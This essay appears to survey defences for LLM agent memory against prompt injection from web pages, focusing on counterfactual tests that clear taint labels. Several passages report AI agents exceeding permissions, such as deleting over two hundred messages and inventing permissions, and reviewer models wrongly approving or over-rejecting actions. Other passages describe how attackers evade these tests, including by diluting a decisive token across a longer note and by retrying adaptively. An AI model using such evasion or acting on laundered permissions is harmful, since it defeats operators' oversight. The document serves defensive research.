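A tester can guard against a misleading substitute by using several, including deletion, neutral text of the same length and pages that contradict the note. If any of them changes the note, the label stays. But a contradictory page can have influence that the original page didn't. For example, a page that says 03:00 may change the hour in the note even if the original page never mentioned one. For clearing a label, the most relevant comparison is with a run that contains no untrusted material, and the other substitutes are useful mainly as extra checks.

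### Influence from an earlier step

The web page may have influenced the note before the agent started writing it. Suppose a stranger wrote on the page that an outside contractor usually receives backup reports. The agent then looks up the contractor in the company's staff directory and copies the address into the note. If the tester deletes the page but keeps the directory entry, the agent will probably write the same note. The address came from a trusted source, but the agent looked it up because of what the stranger wrote.

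*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests* shows how a test's design can cause it to miss this kind of influence. In the experiments, a proposer reasons privately and then makes a public statement, which a verifier reads. The test replaces the private reasoning but keeps the public statement word for word, so it can't detect any effect the reasoning had on the statement's wording.

The test did find another route. The model had processed the public statement with the private reasoning in view, which affected the internal representations that the verifier used. At a threshold of 0.05 nats per token, the proposer influenced the verifier in 23.6 to 39.3 percent of comparisons, depending on the version of the model. Blocking this route reduced the score to exactly zero in all 13,734 control comparisons. That result is correct for the routes the test examined, but the private reasoning may still have determined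 every word of the public statement.

A page can also influence the agent's choice of tools. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent*, a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its research to an outside address instead of running code locally. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that an agent can also learn from being denied access to a file, so deleting the page that prompted the attempt doesn't remove what the agent learned.

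LLMbda accounts for earlier steps with a pc label like the one described above, so anything a program computes at a line it reached because of an untrusted page is also untrusted. An influence test can approximate this by rerunning everything from the point before the agent read the page, including searches and tool calls.

Some of those calls have real effects, such as sending mail. Garby and colleagues' agent practises its plans with simulated tools before it uses the real ones, and a tester could also use simulated tools to repeat the session. The result would depend on how closely the simulated tools matched the real ones. If the page also influenced an older note that the agent used, the rerun would have to exclude that note as well.

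### What the note leaves out

Suppose the runbook tells the agent to send the report only after checking that the backup is complete. The web page calls such checks a waste of time, and the agent leaves the check out of its note. The page has made the note dangerous, even though every word of the note comes from the runbook.

Scoring an existing note with and without a page may not reveal that the page led the model to leave something out. Without the page, the model might give the note's words nearly the same probability but then add a sentence about the check. The difference appears only in the probability of stopping where the note stops, so a score that leaves out the end-of-text marker can't detect the omission.

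Garby and colleagues found a similar weakness in CaMeL, an agent defence that tracks labels while running code. In a simplified example, a program sets a public variable to "rich", then changes it if the customer's secret balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. For a rich customer, the variable doesn't change, so it stays public and reveals that the balance is high. LLMbda prevents this kind of leak by blocking changes to public data when a secret determines whether the change happens.

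For the server agent, the tester should include the end marker in the score and also have the agent write several new notes without the page. If most of these mention the check and the original doesn't, the label should stay. But if the page leads the agent not to write a note at all, no test will run. The limit on harmful notes doesn't help either, because it covers only what enters trusted memory.

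### Words that matter later

Influence can also go undetected until circumstances change. Suppose the page leads the agent to add "if the mail server is down, use the contractor's address". A test that compares what the agent does today will find no difference while the mail server is working.

Comparing the texts of the notes would reveal that clause, but a subtler change could go undetected. The page might cause the agent to write "the usual reports address" where it would otherwise have written ops@company.example. If that is the only reports address in memory, a judge comparing the meanings of the two notes may reasonably call them equivalent. But they would stop being equivalent if a later message gave the agent another reports address.

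Requiring notes to contain exact addresses and hours, or clearing only notes that contain no conditions, would prevent some of these errors. Testing the note again when the agent uses it, as NeuroTaint does, is more thorough, but it requires the operator to keep the label that the first test was supposed to remove.

### How averaging hides one word

Even with a perfect comparison run, a threshold based on an average can miss a decisive word. Suppose the runbook contains both addresses, and the agent writes a 50-token note that sends the report to the contractor. Once the address has begun, the runbook makes the rest easy to predict, so the choice of address depends on one token. The model gives that token a probability of 0.9 with the page and 0.001 without it, while the other 49 tokens are equally likely in both runs.

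The probability of the whole note is then 900 times lower without the page. Perplexity spreads this difference over all 50 tokens, so it rises by a factor of

900^(1/50) ≈ 1.15.

If the note's perplexity is 1.25 with the page, it is about 1.43 without it. The rise of 0.18 is below Siddiqui and colleagues' tolerance of 0.2, so the note passes. If the operator then cleared the note instead of regenerating it, the contractor's address would enter memory as trusted.

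In terms of the earlier limit, a tolerance of 0.2 lets the page multiply the probability of this note by up to (1.45/1.25)⁵⁰, or about 1,700. The threshold of 0.05 nats per token in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests* is stricter. It allows a factor of about 12 for a 50-token note, so this note would fail, but the same 900-fold change would pass in any note longer than 136 tokens. A stranger could therefore hide a decisive word by getting the agent to lengthen the note with words the runbook already made likely.

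An address that appears nowhere in the runbook is easier to catch. If the address has eight tokens and removing the page lowers each token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, the perplexity of the whole output rises from 1.25 to about 3.7. Averaging is most dangerous when the page influences a choice between options that trusted sources already contain. It is just as dangerous when the page causes the agent to leave out a "not" or end a note one sentence too early.

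An operator can avoid the problem by limiting the total fall in log-probability, or by scoring the address and the hour separately. A strict limit on the total would also keep the label on many harmless notes, because the probability might fall just as far if the page led the agent to write "end" instead of its usual "finish". Scoring the important values separately avoids some of these failures, but someone has to decide in advance which values are important.

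### What a failed test shows

A failed test is evidence that the source influenced the output, but not that the influence was harmful. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests* makes this point about its own measure, since a verifier is supposed to consider the proposer's public argument. Similarly, the web page might have changed the server agent's note by supplying the correct address, or merely by prompting the agent to use the 24-hour clock.

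Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a standard that allows useful influence. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and J the agent's decision. They require

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every addition δ that doesn't change the correct answer. An agent reviewing a scientific paper may respond to its results, but its verdict shouldn't change because someone has added a sentence saying that leading experts admire the work.

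Like noninterference, this standard has to hold for every possible addition, so a few reruns can't establish it. Applying it also requires knowing which additions leave the correct answer unchanged. An influence test doesn't provide that information, and in the case of the server agent's note, the operator would already need to know the right address. If the note fails the test, the operator should keep the label and, if the address is needed, ask a trusted colleague to confirm it.

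## How much risk remains after a passed test

A note that passes the test may still have been influenced by the web page. The test can miss that influence in two ways. The tester may have run the model too few times to notice a real difference, which is sampling error. Or the comparison may be faulty, for example because a second untrusted page with the same address stayed in the context, so the test measured only the effect of removing one of two copies. More runs reduce sampling error but can't repair a faulty comparison.

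An operator who clears thousands of notes needs to know the false-pass rate, the share of influenced notes that the whole procedure passes. Measuring it requires running the procedure on notes whose history the tester already knows.

### A few reruns of one note

Scoring avoids sampling error because it gives the exact difference for one pair of prompts. But it requires the model's probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. Rerunning a whole session, with its searches and tool calls, still leaves sampling error because each rerun yields only one sample.

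*AttriGuard*'s ideal measure is a log-probability difference like Δ, comparing how likely a tool call is with the original material and with a version that has less power to steer the agent. Because commercial models don't expose these probabilities, the defence runs the agent once on the weakened material and allows the call if an equivalent one appears. If a call has a 95 percent probability with the original material and 20 percent with the weakened version, a single rerun will still let it through one time in five.

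More runs help only if the tester combines their results well. *Ghost in the Agent* tested NeuroTaint on five runs of each scenario and counted a flow as detected if at least three runs raised an alarm. If a detector notices a subtle influence in 40 percent of runs, this majority rule catches it only 32 percent of the time, which is worse than a single run. Keeping the label after any alarm in five runs would catch it 92 percent of the time, but would also raise a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per run to 23 percent overall. This stricter rule is probably still better for deciding whether to remove labels, because a false alarm only leaves a harmless note restricted.

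### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose the runbook contains both addresses, and the agent writes five notes with the page and five without it. All five notes written with the page name the contractor, as do two of the five written without it. An ordinary significance test assumes that the page has no effect and rejects that assumption only if it would make the results unlikely. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, well above the customary 0.05, so the tester finds no significant difference. Yet the page may have more than doubled the chance that a note names the contractor.

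A rule that clears notes on this basis makes weak tests easier to pass. With three runs on each side, even if all three runs on one side produced contractor notes and none on the other did, the p-value would be 0.10, so every note would pass.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the page does matter and clears the note only if the results rule out an effect above a stated size:

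1. Before running anything, choose the outcome that matters, here the contractor's address, and the largest acceptable change in its probability, say 5 percentage points.
2. Run the agent many times with and without the page, and compute a 90 percent confidence interval for the change.
3. Pass the note only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

This procedure wrongly passes a change of 5 points or more at most about 5 percent of the time. It also takes a lot of runs. If the contractor's address has a probability of one half with or without the page, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about

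n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,700

runs on each side. And 5 points is a generous margin, since a page with an effect just below it could still change the address in almost one note in twenty. Statistics can't choose the margin, because the right one depends on what a wrong address would cost.

### Zero errors in n trials

To measure the false-pass rate, a tester could plant an address that appears nowhere else, collect the notes that contain it, and count how many pass. If the true false-pass rate is q, the chance of seeing no false pass in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that leaves this chance at 5 percent or more is

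q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Influenced notes tested, with no false pass | Highest plausible false-pass rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test with a perfect score on 20 notes could therefore still miss about one influenced note in seven. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 2 percent on the success rate of the attacks in Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, where all 192 attempts failed.

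Only notes that an untrusted source influenced count towards n. If such a source influenced one in a hundred of the agent's notes, testing 300 notes from the agent's ordinary work provides about three useful trials.

The formula also requires independent trials drawn from the cases the test will be used on. Three hundred notes made from one template, each with a different address, may all pass or fail for the same reason, so they count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. The influence of a planted address is also easy to detect, so a perfect score on planted notes doesn't show how often the test would miss a page that made the agent leave out a check or prefer the runbook's other address. If the tester adjusts the threshold until every planted note fails, the perfect score is no longer evidence of a low miss rate, and the tester needs a fresh set of notes to estimate that rate.

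### Published miss rates

Nobody appears to have published a false-pass rate for counterfactual influence tests used to remove taint labels from memory notes. *AgentKernel* proposes giving each memory item the least restrictive label that keeps its "utility loss" below a threshold, but such a threshold doesn't limit how often the chosen label is wrong. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that labelling rules that survive an agent's rewriting still need research.

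The closest available figures come from *Ghost in the Agent*. NeuroTaint's counterfactual check missed 3 of the 40 cases that depended on it, or 7.5 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 18 percent. Of the 13 flows that the whole system missed, 10 required it to recognise content that the agent had reworded. This matters for notes because they are usually summaries. In the scenarios built on Mem0, a memory system for agents, NeuroTaint missed 3 of 10, so the true rate could be as high as about 61 percent.

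None of these figures measures the risk an operator faces after a passed test, because NeuroTaint audits tool calls and its counterfactual check relies on a judge model's prediction. The missed-label rates from Siddiqui and colleagues can't be used instead, because they don't measure influence.

Another problem with designed scenarios is that the intended influence may not occur. When the agent's model was changed from GPT-4.1 mini to Claude Opus 4.6, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5 to 54.7 percent. The paper suggests that stronger models often stopped the attack before the sensitive action. If so, many of the apparent misses were cases with no influence to find. The benchmark can't separate these from real misses because its labels record what each scenario was meant to do. A benchmark for clearing labels would have to confirm in each run that the source changed the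 note.

### An attacker who keeps trying

Attackers violate the assumptions of the zero-error formula because they don't choose pages at random. They look for pages that pass the test and reuse them.

Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

A test that catches all 300 influenced notes in a trial set could still have a false-pass rate of 1 percent, so this attacker could still succeed more often than not. Keeping the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5 percent requires a false-pass rate of about 0.05 percent. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate takes around 5,800 trials without an error, or about 58 for every attempt the attacker can make. For 10,000 attempts, it would take more than 580,000 trials.

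Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If the test scores the note exactly, submitting the same page and getting the same note again gains nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one with a similar model can practise in private. The small substitute models that Štorek and colleagues used to measure influence probably reduce the computation needed for such practice.

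The monitor can limit the number of attempts. If it stopped clearing notes from a website after three failed tests, an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would have about a 3 percent chance overall. This protection works only if the monitor sees the attempts and can link them to the same attacker.

The defence tested in *AttriGuard* was less reliable when attackers adapted to it. None of the fixed attacks succeeded in 882 test cases from AgentDojo. If those cases had been independent and representative, the true success rate would have been at most 0.34 percent. When attackers knew how the defence worked and could revise their attacks, 6.6 percent succeeded against an agent using Gemini 2.5, about 19 times that limit. Adaptive attacks succeeded 29.5 to 82.0 percent of the time against other defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

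The researchers gave these attackers more knowledge than they expect real ones to have, so 6.6 percent is a stress-test result, not a forecast. It measures harmful tool calls and excludes attacks that work only by changing the agent's text, which are most like a misleading note. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the more pessimistic conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but an operator who assumes the opposite needs evidence from adaptive attacks on the specific test they use.

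### Five bad notes among thousands

Suppose an agent's memory holds 10,000 tainted notes, of which an attacker has influenced 100 and the other 9,900 are harmless. The test passes 5 percent of the attacker's notes and 80 percent of the harmless ones. The system therefore clears

0.05 × 100 + 0.80 × 9,900 = 5 + 7,920 = 7,925 notes.

One cleared note in 1,585 is the attacker's, compared with one note in 100 before the test. The test also makes much more memory usable. But the monitor now treats five of the attacker's notes as trusted, up from none before the test.

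The share of bad notes can be a misleading measure of safety, as a few changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Notes cleared | Attacker's notes cleared | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,925 | 5 | 0.063% |
| Ten times as many harmless notes | 79,205 | 5 | 0.006% |
| Attacker adapts, and 40% of the attacker's notes pass | 7,960 | 40 | 0.50% |
| Stricter threshold: 1% of the attacker's notes and 40% of harmless notes pass | 3,961 | 1 | 0.025% |

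Adding harmless notes cuts the share of bad notes to a tenth but doesn't remove any bad notes. An adaptive attacker can increase the number of bad notes eightfold while the share stays at half a percent, and an operator who watches only the average might miss the increase.

Spot checks may also miss the bad notes. If someone carefully examined a random sample of 300 of the 7,925 cleared notes, there would be an 82 percent chance that it contained none of the five bad ones. By the zero-error formula, finding no bad notes in the sample would rule out only a bad share above about 1 percent, or 79 notes.

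### What leakage measures can bound

Quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's output reveals about its inputs, offers other ways to limit the risk. Researchers developed it mainly to protect secrets. For a tainted note, the web page takes the place of the secret, and the aim is to limit how much the page can affect the note.

One basic measure is the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate anyone could achieve when guessing the input from the output. If input s has probability π(s) and leads to output o with probability P(o | s), then

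R* = 1 − Σₒ maxₛ P(o | s) π(s).

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent sees the page, and someone reads the agent's note and guesses whether it saw the page. If the page has no influence, even the best guesser is wrong half the time. If the best guesser is wrong 45 percent of the time, the statistical distance between notes written with and without the page is 1 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.10. The page can therefore raise the chance of any kind of harmful note by at most 10 percentage points. That could still be a large increase if such notes would otherwise almost never occur.

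The Bayes risk is hard to estimate by running the system from outside. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) explain in *F-BLEAU* that the traditional method counts how often each output follows each input. One tool that does this needs many more runs than the number of inputs times the number of outputs. With two inputs and 10,000 possible notes, that is many more than 20,000 runs, and free text allows far more than 10,000 notes.

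They propose guessing the input from the most similar outputs seen so far. In one artificial system with 100 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this reduced the number of runs needed from 35,016 to 333. In another, which they designed so that similarity would mislead, it needed more runs than counting did. Notes may be closer to the misleading case, since two notes that differ only in the email address look almost identical. A method that overlooks the address makes avoidable errors, which make the page seem less influential than it is.

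Cherubin and colleagues also point out that no estimator can guarantee its accuracy for every system after a finite number of runs. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves related impossibility results for differential privacy, which limits how much more likely any output can be under one input than under another. The obstacle is that the output with the largest ratio between these two probabilities may be too rare to appear in the tester's sample. Scoring a particular note avoids this problem because the tester computes that note's ratio directly, without finding the largest ratio among all possible notes.

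A low average flow can also conceal a large effect on a rare note. Suppose a page has no effect on 999 notes in 1,000, but in the remaining one it lets a stranger choose freely among 1,024 addresses. That choice carries 10 bits, so the average flow is only 0.01 bits per note. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) distinguishes guarantees that hold for every output from those that hold with high probability or only on average. An operator worried about that one note needs a guarantee that holds for every output, or at least one with a very small chance of failure.

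The measures also assume different attackers. Cherubin and colleagues explain that mutual information suits an attacker with unlimited guesses at a secret, while the Bayes risk allows only one guess, and that the two can rank programs very differently. Romanelli and Palamidessi (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, estimate a more general measure that can represent attackers with other goals and abilities. A result that covers only one attempt underestimates the risk from a stranger who can keep rewriting a page.

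Limiting what the agent may write gives a firmer bound on leakage. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) notes that maximal leakage, a worst-case measure, can never exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, for any secret and any computation. If the agent may take only a whole hour from the web page, there are 24 possible answers, so the limit is about 4.6 bits. A free-text note of 50 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, could carry about 780 bits. The limit for the hour can be calculated without reruns and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. But a few bits can still do harm, since one bit is enough to choose between two addresses.

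Bounds that use influence measurements tend to be conditional. *CausalArmor*, for example, derives a conditional, exponentially small upper bound on the chance of a malicious action, but the bound applies to an agent working from cleaned material, not from an unaltered note.

### The cost of reruns

In *AttriGuard*'s experiments, the defence roughly doubled the agent's token use with a single replay at each step. An equivalence test with 1,700 runs on each side would need 34 million runs for 10,000 notes, which is more than any operator is likely to do. Scoring needs far less computation where the probabilities are available, because one comparison takes two passes per note.

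Methods that look inside the model face a similar trade-off. According to Štorek and colleagues, estimating the sum behind a GIF score to within a fraction ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, takes

2 + 4 / (ε√δ)

random probes. An error of at most 10 percent with a 5 percent chance of failure requires 181 probes for each output token, or about 9,000 for a 50-token note. Reducing the chance of failure to 0.1 percent raises the total to about 63,000. Even the larger number would control only the error in estimating the score, not the risk that a low score hides a decisive influence.

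The operator might measure the false-pass rate once, using 5,800 planted notes, and apply the result to every later note. But the result applies only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and threshold, so the operator would have to measure again after replacing the model. Testing with adaptive attacks also takes skilled people or a lot of computing time, and failing to find a successful attack may only mean that the search was too short.

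An operator could save money by testing a note only when a later session needs to rely on it, much as *CausalArmor* tests only privileged actions. Many notes would then never need a test. The system would have to store the original session for the rerun and keep the note's taint label until the test.

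## What a wrongly cleared note does in agent memory

A wrongly cleared note can do harm repeatedly, unlike a single email sent to the wrong address. It stays in the agent's memory and can mislead every session that retrieves it, including sessions for tasks nobody had in mind when the agent wrote it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study of attacks on agent memory, found that agents designed to write and retrieve notes more aggressively were easier to exploit.

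The error can also spread to other notes. Suppose the system wrongly clears a note that gives the contractor's address for backup reports. A month later, another session reads the note and includes the address in a summary of the company's routine jobs. All the inputs to the summary carry trusted labels, so the monitor labels the summary trusted too. No influence test runs, because the summary has no taint label to clear. A third session may copy the address into a checklist for new staff. If someone then deletes the first note, the address remains in the summary and the checklist.

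### How one false pass leads to another

A wrongly cleared note also weakens later tests. Suppose the agent reads a second web page that gives the contractor's address, then writes a new note. The tester removes the page but leaves the old note in the comparison run because it counts as trusted. The agent writes the same address again, and the new note passes. Regeneration has the same weakness, since the old note is one of the trusted sources. An operator who measures the false-pass rate on an agent with a clean memory may therefore underestimate the rate for an agent that has been running for months.

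Small influences can also accumulate. Under the strictest rule considered so far, the system clears a note only if the page made it at most e^ε times as likely. If a session relies on k notes cleared under this rule, the limits multiply. For any harmful combination C of k notes,

P(the agent writes C and the system clears all k notes) ≤ e^(kε) P₀(C).

With ε at 0.7, the chance of a harmful set of ten notes can rise to at most about 1,100 times its original value, compared with about twice for a single note. Reaching that limit would require every note to be biased in the same direction. A website that the agent consults each week might come close by suggesting first that the contractor is reliable, then that the contractor handles backups, and so on. The monitor could add up the scores of all the notes that a session reads, but only if it keeps each note's score after removing the label.

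### What later reviewers miss

In some agent systems, a second language model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and this check might catch a bad note. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested eleven models as reviewers on 40 actions that would be legitimate only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. Each reviewer also saw a note claiming that the action was authorised. One version of the note marked the claim "UNVERIFIED" and attributed it to another agent, while the other just stated the claim.

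Removing the mark raised approval from 5 to 60 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. Five of the eleven models responded strongly to the mark. The other six already approved at least 65 percent of the time with it. The bare version dropped both the attribution and the word "UNVERIFIED", so the main comparison can't separate their effects. In a further check on Qwen2.5-14B, approval was 87 percent with the attribution alone, compared with 16 percent for "UNVERIFIED".

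Hu also found that models often drop such marks without being told to. When five models compressed marked claims into memory notes, between 36 and 90 percent of the notes no longer showed that the claim was unverified. In a full chain of summariser, memory and reviewer, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5 percent to between 57 and 81 percent. A better summariser kept the wording 98 percent of the time, but approval was still 43 to 48 percent. It often put the authorisation first and the caveat at the end.

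Rewriting a note can't remove its taint label, but once the system clears the label, a later reviewer can judge the note only by its text, as Hu's reviewers had to without the mark.

Most of Hu's models were small, but larger ones also struggle when they can't see where a claim came from. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came either from the user, who could authorise a later action, or from a source that couldn't. When seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given a memory of the claim with no source, they took the action in 50.3 percent of the cases where it was forbidden and 49.4 percent of the cases where it was allowed. With correct source labels added as separate metadata, they took 5.8 percent of the forbidden actions and 53.9 percent of the allowed ones. When the source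 was described in the text of the memory instead, they still took 40.5 percent of the forbidden actions.

### Summaries that pass a filter

Checking a note's content cannot replace knowing its history. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The remaining agents had neutral instructions and read both the message they were answering and a running summary of the discussion.

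Every summary passed a standard toxicity filter, but with GPT-4o mini, later replies averaged a toxicity score of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The message accounted for part of this 0.140 gap, but when agents saw only the summary, the gap was still 0.097. The effect varied greatly between models, and on Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 0.015.

The experiment used a toxicity filter, and an influence test might well have rejected these summaries. The results are more informative about how to repair a wrongly cleared note. When Wang and colleagues rewrote toxic summaries after the agent had produced them, the gap on GPT-4o mini was still 0.086. When they cleaned the messages before the agent summarised them, the gap fell below 0.001. An operator who discovers a wrongly cleared note should therefore have the agent rewrite it from clean sources, because editing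 out the suspicious words may leave the influence in place.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Some notes record what the agent may do, so an error in one can change its powers. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, argue that memory is in effect part of an agent's authorisation policy. They cite an email agent that, when it compressed its context, lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

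Their tests involve no attacker. In one, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. A routine record later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory treats this as a change in the permission, and a second model then orders refreshments.

Cerruti and colleagues had seven models update structured memories step by step, and the models created false permissions for up to 45.4 percent of unauthorised requests. Models that acted on these memories carried out the unauthorised action in 99.0 percent of trials. When the faulty memory was replaced with a correct one, they did so in only one of 390 trials. A model would probably act on a wrongly cleared note just as readily, since it has no other record to compare the note with.

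The agent's own actions can reinforce the error. Cerruti and colleagues added a log of those actions to the history the models used to update their memories. The models created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control with neutral messages. If the server agent sends one report to the contractor, a later session might take the log entry as evidence that the contractor should receive reports.

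One safeguard, a filter, kept a permission only if everyone it cited had the power to grant it. This reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but legitimate actions also fell from 93.1 to 53.2 percent, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that power. Rebuilding the memory from the full history at regular intervals avoided this loss, but it used up to three times as many input tokens and requires the operator to keep that history.

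### Blaming the model

When a bad note does cause harm, investigators may look for the cause in the wrong place. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this the Misattribution Gap. In their example, a company's board reports keep including customer numbers that its rules forbid. The company retrains the model, but the numbers return, because the cause is a document in shared memory that an outsider wrote to look like a compliance policy.

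In the paper's experiments, an existing method for tracing agent failures blamed the model in all 64 cases where a planted document had caused the harm. The paper also proves that any record of sessions from an agent with a poisoned memory could have come from a misaligned model with a clean memory, so the agent's behaviour alone can't show which is at fault. Removing memory entries and running the agent again can distinguish the two, and the paper's version of this test found the responsible entry 87.5 percent of the time without false alarms.

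Missing labels let the attack through. With the planner of Costa and colleagues, the document's label disappeared between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Storing the label with the memory entry blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. Each note that wrongly passed the influence test would lose its taint label and expose the agent to the same attack. An investigator who found the note would see a trusted label and have little reason to suspect it.

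### Keeping the evidence beside the note

*MemLineage* keeps a permanent record with every memory entry. The record contains the writer's identity, the entry's trust level, and hashes (digital fingerprints) of the original source and of the prompt the agent was reading. It also lists the entry's parents, which are the earlier entries that influenced it, and weights each link by the strength of that influence. A digital signature covers the record, and an append-only log lets others detect later changes.

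An entry becomes untrusted if a chain of links connects it to an outside source and every link is above a set threshold. The monitor then refuses sensitive actions that rely on the entry, though the agent can still recall it.

MemLineage also uses measured influence to decide which notes to restrict, so it can make similar mistakes. In one of the paper's simulations, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30 percent weaker than the one before. The fifth link has a weight of about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would miss it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* lists MemLineage among the designs that laundering defeats.

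An operator who finds that the threshold was too high can lower it and recompute every label from the stored weights. A system that tests notes could allow the same correction by keeping the taint label and recording the test's score alongside it, with the material removed and the model and threshold used. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes separating how useful a memory is from what it may authorise, and storing the history of how the agent has transformed each note.

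### Tracing harm back to a note

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful output and look for the memory entries that caused it. Let q be the request that led to the harm, y the harmful output, and yᵢ the output when the agent answers the same request without entry i. The influence of the entry is

h(q, y) − h(q, yᵢ),

where h scores how harmful an output is. They combine this with a second score for entries that contradict similar ones, then delete the entries with the highest totals.

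Tests of the method used memories in which 15 to 20 percent of the entries were malicious. Before the audit, attacks succeeded 50 to 83 percent of the time. Afterwards, none succeeded in five of the six combinations of model and task, and 10 percent succeeded in the sixth. Deleting the same number of entries at random made little difference.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the influence score may be less effective when several entries support the same harmful output. A wrongly cleared note tends to create this situation, because the note, the summary and the checklist may all contain the contractor's address. The second score may not help either, since the three entries are consistent. An auditor who knows that the summary and the checklist came from the note can remove all three at once, but this requires a record of each entry's parents.

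### Revoking and replaying dependent notes

Once someone has identified the source of the problem, the system can undo what followed from it. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a method with three steps:

1. Follow the records of parents from the suspicious source to every stored note that descends from it, and revoke those notes.
2. Run the affected writing steps again with clean inputs, so that the agent recovers the harmless facts those notes contained.
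3. If this would be unsafe, restore an earlier copy of the whole memory and replay everything since.

In one test, a malicious file led an agent to save a note telling it to consult a restricted document about travel expenses. The agent also saved the harmless fact that contractors could claim $45 a day for meals. The method revoked four items and replayed two writing steps, which removed the bad instruction but kept the meal limit.

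In eight simulated tasks with separate memory notes, selective replay and full rollback both stopped the attack and kept 75 percent of the useful facts. After detection, selective replay used 9 model calls and full rollback used 17. When the agent kept one rolling summary, selective replay always fell back to full rollback and saved nothing. Uyar's guarantee requires complete records of parents, a replay that gives the same result each time, and a correct list of suspicious sources.

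The operator also loses more when each note covers more of the conversation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which forgetting 1 percent of a conversation's turns erased 73.0 percent of the derived memories when the agent summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 percent when it summarised four turns at a time.

Repairs can fail even after the system has found the right notes. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement. None of the systems enforced the revocation by default, and agents acted on the old policy. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that a system may have to hold back a repaired note until the notes it depends on are also repaired. *MemTX* (2026), another repair system, can't reach a note whose source nobody recorded. It can only log the damage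 from irreversible actions, such as a refund the agent has already paid.

The table shows what an operator would have to save for each approach.

| Approach | Save when the system clears the note | Save later |
|---|---|---|
| Stored lineage (*MemLineage*) | Writer, hashes of the source and prompt, parents and their weights, trust level, signature | The same record for every note derived from it |
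| Counterfactual audit (Tan and colleagues) | The note under a fixed identifier | The request, the retrieved entries and the output of each harmful session |
| Revocation and replay (Uyar) | The note's parents and the exact inputs to the step that wrote it | Parents and inputs for every dependent note, plus earlier copies of the memory |

Few systems are prepared to recover from a wrongly cleared note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll memory back. None reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required.

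### Warnings that are always on

Permanent labels can do harm too. If every note the agent has written since reading the web is labeled untrusted, the operator may face so many warnings that they stop reading them, including the important ones. Clearing the harmless notes would then make the remaining labels more effective.

Some evidence suggests that people review requests less carefully when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). *Project Hermes* (2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-interaction alerts and similar warnings.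 *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that safety was highest when the system referred only some risky actions to a human reviewer, because each extra request made the reviewer less careful.

Some of the evidence on people is less clear. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation among people reviewing AI-written code and found a change in their behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews.

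Models can overreact to warnings as well. When Hu kept the "UNVERIFIED" mark in the agent chain, the three reviewers rejected between 47 and 100 percent of safe requests. Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the most restrictive label that any of its possible sources would justify. The models then took only 5.1 percent of the forbidden actions and the same share of the permitted ones.

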